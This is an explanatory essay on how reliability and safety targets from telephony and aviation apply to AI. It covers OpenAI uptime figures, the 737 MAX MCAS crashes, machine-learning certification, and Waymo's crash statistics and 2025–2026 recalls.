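A company can report five nines of uptime for an AI service that answers every question incorrectly. Bell's engineers avoided confusing uptime with correctness by setting separate objectives for downtime and for mishandled calls. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, an article on applying reliability engineering to AI, likewise counts both crashes and incorrect outputs as failures.

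For December 2025 to March 2026, OpenAI reported 99.91% uptime for ChatGPT and 99.99% for its APIs, through which other companies' software uses its models. It reported 99.95% for Sora, its video generator, and 100% for Codex, its coding agent. At 99.91%, ChatGPT would be down for about eight hours a year, slightly more than Bellcore allowed for local telephone networks. Four months is too short to establish that Codex meets five nines, which would allow less than two minutes of downtime over that period. The figures are averages across customers, models and types of error, and OpenAI warns that a particular customer's experience may differ.

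Pingoru, an independent tracker, provides a rougher measure for later in 2026. Its *OpenAI Outage History* lists 40 incidents in September. In 129 of the month's 720 hours, or 18%, at least one incident was open. Pingoru includes incidents of any severity in any OpenAI product and counts a small fault in one feature the same as a complete outage, so this doesn't mean OpenAI was down 18% of the time.

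These figures don't measure accuracy, which usually matters more to users. Suppose a chatbot has 99.91% uptime and answers 95% of questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, about one gets no answer and about 50 get a wrong one. Raising uptime to five nines would add about one correct answer per 1,000 questions, while raising accuracy to 96% would add about ten.

Users notice an outage at once, and they can wait or look elsewhere. A caller who reaches the wrong number also finds out within seconds. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may never learn that the answer was wrong, or may learn it only after acting on it. The company that runs the chatbot may not know either, because it can measure uptime automatically, but someone has to know the right answers to measure accuracy.

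If "available" means giving correct answers, the availability formula shows how much a delay in noticing a fault reduces availability. Suppose a fault appears on average after a year of correct operation. If the operator notices and repairs it within five minutes, the service has five nines. If nobody notices for 30 days, availability falls to 92.4%, even though the number of faults is the same.

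One remedy is to turn wrong answers into visible failures. *Five Nine Problems* suggests building a system that handles only the cases it can get right and passes the rest to something else, such as a person. It is hard to recognise which cases to pass on. If a model would answer 5% of questions wrongly and its operator wants at most one wrong answer in 100,000 questions, the system has to catch all but one in 5,000 mistakes, or 99.98% of them.

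## Airliners and the one-in-a-billion target

Bell's engineers set one target for downtime and a looser one for mishandled calls. Civil aviation goes further and sets a separate limit for each level of harm, so a manufacturer can't make up for a rare deadly fault with a good record on harmless ones.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, describes five levels of "failure condition" in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, whatever combination of faults caused it. European regulators use the same five levels.

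| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
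| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity from a minor failure divides the permitted probability by 100. If the aim is to allow the same expected harm at every level, a catastrophe counts as a million times as bad as a minor failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite the one-in-a-billion figure as a precedent for AI agents, but their severity weights differ by only a factor of four.

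The limits are averages over all the hours a type of aircraft will fly, and even here an average can mislead. Suppose a fault in an automatic landing system would cause a crash once in 100 million landings. If each flight lasts ten hours, that is one crash in a billion hours, which looks acceptable. When a fault matters only at one stage of a flight, the FAA therefore tells manufacturers to calculate the risk per flight and treat the flight as if it lasted an hour. By that method, the landing system's risk is ten times the limit.

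### Where the figure comes from

The one-in-a-billion limit dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s and the British rules that followed. The FAA describes how British regulators arrived at it:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours ($10^{-6}$).
2. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. In a new aircraft, such faults should therefore cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours ($10^{-7}$).
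3. Adding up the risk from every possible fault was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: $10^{-7}/100 = 10^{-9}$.

This strict target therefore began as a comparison with the ordinary aircraft of its day. It avoids the main weakness of the average-human rule because regulators compared only severe accidents, so fewer minor faults couldn't offset more crashes.

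All three inputs were rough, but the FAA has kept the resulting values because aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service. The FAA also says the values are not goals for the accident rate. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a catastrophic condition exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in the fleet. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would have six catastrophic accidents on average. The fleet's record can therefore be acceptable only if most conditions are well below the limit or there are far fewer than 100 of them.

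According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the one-in-a-billion target to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, although nobody derived it for them. An air taxi may have more or fewer than 100 kinds of failure that could kill its passengers, and there was no long accident record from which to derive a target. The original calculation therefore doesn't show that one in a billion is a sensible limit for air taxis, though it may be.

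Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. Designers must assume that any one part will fail during a flight, so a manufacturer can't justify a critical part by calculating that it fails once in a trillion hours. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Failures of AT&T's paired processors, which ran the same faulty program, would have counted as one. The FAA exempts failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but manufacturers may not use probabilities to argue for an exemption.

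A catastrophe must therefore require at least two independent failures, which is how hardware can reach one in a billion. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of already being present, and the second failure that would make it deadly occurs once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives one in a billion per hour. Engineers can measure individual failure rates like these in a laboratory or in service, so they don't have to observe the combined rate directly.

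### Why testing cannot confirm it

Under the rule of three, confirming the combined rate directly would take three billion hours of flying without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. The length of this testing is a particular problem for software, because engineers can't calculate a program's failure rate from the wear of its parts.

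Butler and Finelli of NASA examined the possible ways around this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, ten times stricter than the FAA's. A system that met it would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

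Another approach is to repair each bug that testing finds and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to the results for this program and five others. If the trend continued, the programs would need between 9 and 58 repairs to reach the target. The last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of running to appear.

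Engineers can also ask separate teams to write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, the program runs once a second, and the system fails when two versions are wrong together. If $p$ is the failure probability of one version, the hourly failure rate with independent failures is about

$$3p^2 \times 3600 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$$

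or one failure in about 90 million hours. If all three versions always failed on the same inputs, the system would fail about once in 280 hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places.

Testing can't easily rule out these joint failures in a very reliable system. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A tester could run the system for 100 years, see no joint failure and conclude that the versions were independent. The tester's estimate of the failure rate would be over 300 times too low.

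Testing works for systems that make few decisions. If a program handles one case a day and needs a tenth of a second for each, a tester could run enough cases, about 400 million, in about 16 months. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testing can't go much faster than real use. Some AI systems decide rarely enough for this approach, but all those test cases would need known answers.

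Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by considering what an observer can reasonably believe after a clean test. If the observer starts with almost no opinion and sees $T$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{T}{T+t}$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of running for a million. An observer who ends the test believing there is an even chance of a million hours without failure must therefore have been almost as optimistic before it began. That optimism may be justified, but only by evidence other than the test. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically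 as "relatively modest".

### What certification relies on instead

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, because nobody can list every state that it and neighbouring systems might be in. Manufacturers may instead use "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and construction. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous the process has to be.

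For software, the process follows an industry standard called DO-178C, which has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace the code back to those requirements and test it against them. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision in the code can change that decision's outcome on its own. Other engineers trace how faults could combine across the aircraft and look for shared causes, such as a burst tyre that could damage two cables meant to be independent, or one sensor that supplies several systems.

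All this work finds many errors, but it doesn't measure how often the finished software fails, and DO-178C doesn't claim that it does. A program can satisfy all 71 objectives and still contain a mistake in its requirements, and two level A programs might have very different failure rates. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, DO-178C gives no guidance on certain models for predicting software reliability because their results did not deserve confidence. By contrast, the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, strongly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, though it acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

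The best argument for development assurance is its record. Flying has become safer even as airlines have put much more software into their aircraft. Butler and Finelli had warned that without a major change in design and verification methods, major disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". This record is good evidence that the whole system of design, training, maintenance and accident investigation works. It is weaker evidence about any one program, because the world's airliners together take decades to fly three billion hours, and different types run different software.

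### The Boeing 737 MAX

This scheme depends on assigning each failure the right level of severity. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

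Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds and increased the maximum distance it could move the tail in a single activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, as major in normal flight and hazardous in an extreme manoeuvre. If it had chosen "catastrophic", the no-single-failure rule would have prohibited relying on one sensor. In choosing the lower classification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the several alarms that a failed sensor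 would also set off. In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crew had no description of it. An FAA analysis after the crash estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault, but the FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the MAX around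 the world, for 20 months in the United States.

Boeing was asking pilots to recover from false activations almost without fail. If a false activation occurred once in 100,000 hours, the limit for a major failure, pilots would have to recover 9,999 times out of 10,000 to keep the resulting crashes below one in a billion hours. Three crews are known to have faced a false activation in service. One, flying the Lion Air aircraft the evening before the crash, switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The other two crashed. If crews did recover 9,999 times out of 10,000, the chance of two or more crashes in three cases would be about three in 100 million.

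Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the controls. Congress told the FAA to make manufacturers document pilots' response times clearly, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance. But the FAA doesn't think it's feasible to calculate how likely crew errors are. If specialists judge that the warnings are recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly. An analysis that gives a one-in-a-billion figure for the machinery can therefore depend on a human success rate that nobody has calculated.

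### Reliable software in an unsafe system

In both crashes, MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do with the reading it received, so a count of software failures would not have included either crash.

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses cases like this to separate reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires. Safety means avoiding accidents, and it is a property of the whole system, including the people who operate, maintain and manage it. Either can exist without the other. MCAS was reliable but unsafe, and a machine that shuts down at every hint of trouble may be very safe but unreliable.

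In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies Leveson's work to AI and argues that researchers mistake the reliability of a model for the safety of the system around it. Suppose a model always gives BP's engineers the correct textbook procedure for isolating a pipe, but their plant has a bypass that the textbook doesn't mention. Making the model more consistent wouldn't help. Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, which is a fair criticism of certifying a model as safe without knowing its use. But a company that installs a general-purpose model for one job can analyse that job's hazards.

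Other researchers find the distinction less useful. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the two terms interchangeably for the probability of failures that affect safety, because the statistics are the same. This works if the engineers have identified every way the system can do harm and count each one as a failure, even when the software meets its specification. On the MAX, Boeing had already listed "unintended activation" as a hazard but misjudged its severity, so a more complete list would not have been enough.

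### How far machine learning fits

Other industries also set stricter targets for more dangerous failures, often as safety integrity levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares several sets of these levels by approximate failure rate.

| One failure in | Aviation software | Cars | General industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion hours | A | | |
| 100 million hours | | D | 4 |
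| 10 million hours | B | B, C | 3 |
| 1 million hours | | A | 2 |
| 100,000 hours | C | | 1 |
| 1,000 hours | D | | |

Lohn warns that treating the levels as only failure rates undersells the standards, particularly for software. For equipment that works only on demand, the industrial levels run from one failure in 10 uses at level 1 to one in 10,000 at level 4.

Carmakers choose a level by rating how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver can control it. An airbag that goes off by itself needs level D, while the failure of both rear lights needs only level A. The third rating makes explicit how much safety is assumed to depend on the driver. Automation can therefore raise the required level, because a fault that an attentive driver could correct becomes uncontrollable when nobody is driving.

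When Lohn compared AI with these levels in 2020, the best image classifiers were wrong more than once in 100 images on a standard benchmark. That error rate, counted per use, met only the lowest industrial level. If each wrong image counts as a failure, a system that processes ten images a second would need to be right 99.999997% of the time to reach even level D in aviation. Models have improved since, but a classifier that erred once in 10,000 images would still fail about 3,600 times as often as level D allows.

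The comparison is harsher than necessary, as Lohn partly acknowledges. People do worse than the best classifiers on the same benchmark, and engineers have long built reliable systems around fallible people. A camera also takes many successive images of the same object, so a system can often ignore one wrong label. But a model that misclassifies an unusual object may do so in every image. This is why Lohn considers performance in unfamiliar conditions more important than the benchmark score.

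A system can also be more reliable than the model inside it. Suppose an accident requires the model to make a dangerous error and a separate, conventional monitor to miss it. If the monitor misses one in 100,000 of these errors, the model can make one every 10,000 hours and the pair still meets the one-in-a-billion target. Testing the model takes about 30,000 hours without a dangerous error, which ten test rigs could complete in four months. Testing the monitor takes about 300,000 trials. But the two must fail independently, and the monitor has to recognise a wrong output without doing the model's job itself. A monitor can easily check that an aircraft stays above a minimum height, but checking that a camera has identified the right runway is much harder.

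Dong and colleagues propose a way to set such component targets. Engineers list the hazards, trace the combinations of faults that could lead to each, and work back to the highest acceptable probability that the model misclassifies a random input from real use. To set the acceptable risk for the whole system, the researchers suggest asking whether it is at least as safe as a conventional system or a human. This comparison with humans is much less of a problem because it concerns accidents rather than individual answers.

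An AI that does a pilot's job might instead qualify as pilots do, through exams and supervised hours. Lohn calls this promising but not a near-term solution, because the existing tests were designed for people. A single program could also make the same mistake across a whole fleet, though testers can examine it far more thoroughly than they could examine thousands of pilots.

Aviation regulators currently treat machine learning as software, which complicates development assurance. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to a written requirement, but nobody writes requirements for the individual numbers in a neural network. Even if the code that runs the network is short and correct, the network may still behave dangerously because of its training data.

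EASA addressed this in a 2024 concept paper with "learning assurance". A manufacturer has to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training and test data represent them, and put a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new data. This brings some statistical measurement back into software certification. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation and consulted on them into February 2026. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been jointly writing a process standard for machine learning, which was still a draft in 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, because a manufacturer can test only the first kind in its final form.

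EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. This is a cautious place to start, but it still relies on the pilot to catch the system's errors, as the MAX did. A manufacturer would need to show that pilots notice when the model is wrong and take over in time, using tests that include the alarms and distractions of a real failure.

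## Waymo's taxis, safer than the average driver and barred from freeways

A driverless taxi has no human driver to catch its mistakes. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same places, they had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (0.01 versus 0.21 per million miles) and 82% fewer that caused any injury (0.67 versus 3.77 per million miles).

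On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's robotaxis from every freeway in the state. The department said they posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept driving into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo's figures are compatible with the DMV's order because they leave out freeways, and the order allows Waymo's taxis to keep driving on all other roads in California. But the cars have also driven past stopped school buses and into floods, and these mistakes hardly affect a crash rate as long as nobody gets hurt.

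### How Waymo compares its cars with people

The 95% figure depends on very few crashes. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than average drivers would have had over the same distance. That implies about 58 crashes for average drivers and three for Waymo, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. If the estimate for average drivers is right, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The evidence from single cities is weaker. Waymo's cars have had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but average drivers would have had only about two over that distance.

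To build the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and official estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. They count only passenger vehicles on the kinds of street the taxis use, which excludes freeways. They give more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most, because crash rates vary widely by area. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

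The researchers count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A taxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous if its one crash in 100 miles were compared with their one crash in 200.

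About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the researchers raise the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They make no such adjustment for serious crashes. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault, but leave out any in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a Waymo taxi brakes oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it.

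The benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk, distracted and speeding ones. To calculate a rate for sober drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles drunk people drive, and nobody has good local figures for that. As a rough check, if dangerous drivers had half of all serious crashes while driving hardly any of the miles, everyone else would have had 29 serious crashes over Waymo's distance. Waymo had three, which is 90% fewer, so its cars are probably safer than the typical sober driver too, at least on city streets.

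About 1.6% of injury crashes involving Waymo's cars were serious, compared with 5.7% for human drivers. Waymo's cars also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did.

Insurance claims are a useful second source because they don't depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re studied 3.8 million miles of Waymo's driving and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared with people driving newer cars, which have better safety features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Swiss Re worked with Waymo on this research, so it is not fully independent.

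Peer-reviewed journals have published Waymo's methods, and anyone can download the data. The Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but only because more cars were on the road.

Waymo says its comparison with human drivers measures how its cars change the existing level of safety. It doesn't claim that the results make the cars "safe enough", and says it uses other methods to decide whether software is fit for release. These include a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that no unreasonable risk remains.

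### Nines per mile

Five nines per mile would be a terrible safety record for a car. It allows one serious crash every 100,000 miles, or about 2,700 over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, compared with the 58 that average drivers would have had.

This table shows the nines for avoiding serious crashes in three units of exposure, assuming an average speed of 25 mph and 12,000 miles of driving a year.

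| Unit of exposure | Average driver | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Mile | 6.7 nines | 8.0 nines |
| Hour | 5.3 nines | 6.6 nines |
| Year | 2.6 nines | 3.9 nines |

The average driver easily exceeds five nines per mile, barely exceeds it per hour and falls far short per year. A regulator who required five nines without naming a unit could be setting a target that the average driver easily meets or one that Waymo has not met. The gap between people and Waymo is 1.3 nines in every row, so the comparison with people is more informative here than the target.

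A rate per mile can also hide a fault that appears only in certain situations. Suppose a taxi comes to a closed lane once every 10,000 freeway miles and drives into one in every 100 of them. It makes this mistake once in a million miles, which is six nines of reliability per mile. But its reliability at closed lanes, which is what matters to the people working in them, is only two nines.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

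Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND explained the difficulty in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the American death rate to be 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no deadlier than that requires

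$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years.

Waymo's cars have now driven almost that far, but the 275-million-mile requirement applies only if nobody has died. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so at most about three of the crashes in its comparison were fatal. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million.

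Even a record without deaths would show little more than that the cars are no deadlier than the national average. Showing that they cause 80% fewer deaths would take nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death. The national average is also a poor benchmark for city taxis, because it includes freeways and country roads.

Indirect evidence suggests that the cars prevent deaths. They have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and their software can't be impaired by alcohol or distracted by a phone. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people had caused all these crashes, so the simulations couldn't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that software might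 cause.

### Past stopped school buses

Five of Waymo's recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 dealt with mistakes that most drivers know how to avoid. Waymo owns all the cars and can change their software remotely, so these recalls don't send them back to a factory.

| Recall | Fault | Cars | Events listed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 citations | No collisions |
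| May 2026 | Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 car | No injuries |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 entries | No collisions listed |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 entries | No collisions or injuries |
| November 2026 | Moving off after losing sight of an officer's stop signal | 4,488 | 1 crash | Probably no injuries |

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began slowing or stopping for buses and then driving past them.

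Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. According to the report, the cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. As a result, the software sometimes wrongly calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus, and moved the car on. Waymo installed a correction across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

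BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reported that Austin's school district listed 19 violations, including at least five after Waymo had told the district about a fix. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

Another case, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car's software sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and none of the vehicles crashed.

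Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. The national association of state directors of pupil transportation asks bus drivers to count violations on a single day each year, and from those counts it has estimated tens of millions of illegal passes in a school year. But people encounter far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

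Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo's cars were "perhaps 10x worse" than people around school buses. He doesn't show the calculation in that article. Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than people do. It could help settle the question by publishing how many stopped buses its cars have encountered.

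In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report, says the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If the problem did stop in March, a later change may have fixed it. But citations are an incomplete measure. Koopman points out that Austin's reports came mainly from cameras on its buses, while Atlanta's depended on someone happening to see a violation.

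### Floods, closed lanes and hand signals

The flood recall followed an incident in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, and slowed down but did not stop. Waymo had not yet found a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, so it restricted where and when its cars could drive in bad weather. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were still entering flooded streets.

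The first freeway recall covered 13 entries into construction zones. In six cases in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards than to staying out of the zone. Waymo suspended freeway driving, changed the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

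The problem came back in October. Wilkins (2026), citing recall filing 26E086 in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its system on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three days later, three more cars drove past cones into a lane closed for construction.

California's order followed within two days. The DMV also pointed to a car on Interstate 280 that had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were deliberately slowing traffic. It said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. Waymo then stopped carrying passengers on freeways in the rest of the country. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026),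 in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall for closed lanes and another for officers' hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

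The hand-signal fault, described in filing 26E087, caused a crash on 8 May. A Waymo car stopped when a police officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the traffic cleared, the car moved into the junction without a new signal and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo found its software didn't reliably keep to an instruction once the person who gave it was out of sight. Waymo has linked no other collision to the fault, and finished installing a correction on 6 November. A federal crash report that seems to describe the same crash gives the car's speed as 8 mph and lists no injuries.

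In a separate incident in January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

### One fault in every car

In each of the three recall filings from December 2025 to July 2026, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected cars had the defect. The software Waymo released in August 2025 gave every car that received it the same fault around school buses.

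Shared software can also cause several failures in one place. Seven cars entered construction zones in the Bay Area on the same day in May, and three entered the same closure in November. When a human driver goes through a road crew's cones, the crew can reasonably expect that the next driver will probably stop, but it can't safely assume this when the next car runs the same software. Traffic can suffer too, as when Waymo's taxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco.

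Waymo finished updating its whole fleet eight weeks after the first known school bus incident. But if an update like this doesn't fully fix the fault, every car still has it. Human drivers have to learn one at a time, though Koopman says only 2% of those caught by Austin's bus cameras offended again.

The August release also shows why a long record doesn't guarantee the safety of new software. A fault first appeared with that release, so the miles Waymo's cars had driven earlier provided no evidence about it. Waymo combines miles from different releases, as researchers often do for other safety technology, because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse.

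The crash rate is a reasonable measure of the overall effect of Waymo's cars, but it is a slow way to detect a dangerous software release. Suppose a release drives 50 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, it would have about half a serious crash on average. A release twice as dangerous would average about one, and would still have a 33% chance of having none. A much worse release would be easier to detect. Software as dangerous as the average driver would have about 11 serious crashes in that distance, so 14 million miles without one would be enough to rule out that level of danger. A fault as narrow as the one at school buses may cause no crashes for months. Waymo found that fault by monitoring its cars and analysing violations.

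### The case for accepting better-than-average cars

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves modelled how many people would die in crashes while regulators waited for better driverless cars. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran hundreds of scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly people would adopt the cars and the cars would improve. The early start saved more lives in nearly every scenario in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some, the difference was over half a million lives.

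A simplified example shows how waiting for safer cars can lead to more deaths. Suppose 40,000 people a year die on the roads when people do all the driving. Driverless cars take over another 2% of the driving each year, starting out 10% safer than people and improving by eight percentage points a year. They save only $40{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 = 80$ lives in the first year, but about 6,600 in the tenth and about 25,500 over the decade. A country that waits ten years for cars that are 90% safer saves none of those lives. It then starts with far fewer driverless cars on the road than if it hadn't waited, so another 7,200 people die each year until it catches up.

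The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cars keep improving. If they start out 10% more dangerous than people and improve at the same pace, they cause about 110 extra deaths in the first two years and still save about 16,700 lives over the decade. Few people would accept a taxi service on those terms. The result also depends on continued adoption. If an early disaster led to a ten-year ban, most of the advantage of starting early would disappear.

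A regulator would also struggle to apply the 10% rule to deaths. Cars that really are 10% safer than the national average would have to drive about 22 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of demonstrating it with 95% confidence. Only a very large service could drive that far, so the regulator would have to approve the cars before knowing whether they met the rule.

Waymo's case is much stronger than the one RAND modelled. Its best estimate for serious crashes on city streets is a 95% reduction, which exceeds 90%, the strictest of RAND's three thresholds. On this measure, anyone who wanted to wait for 90% has little reason to wait longer. The lower end of the confidence interval, 85%, still passes the 75% threshold.

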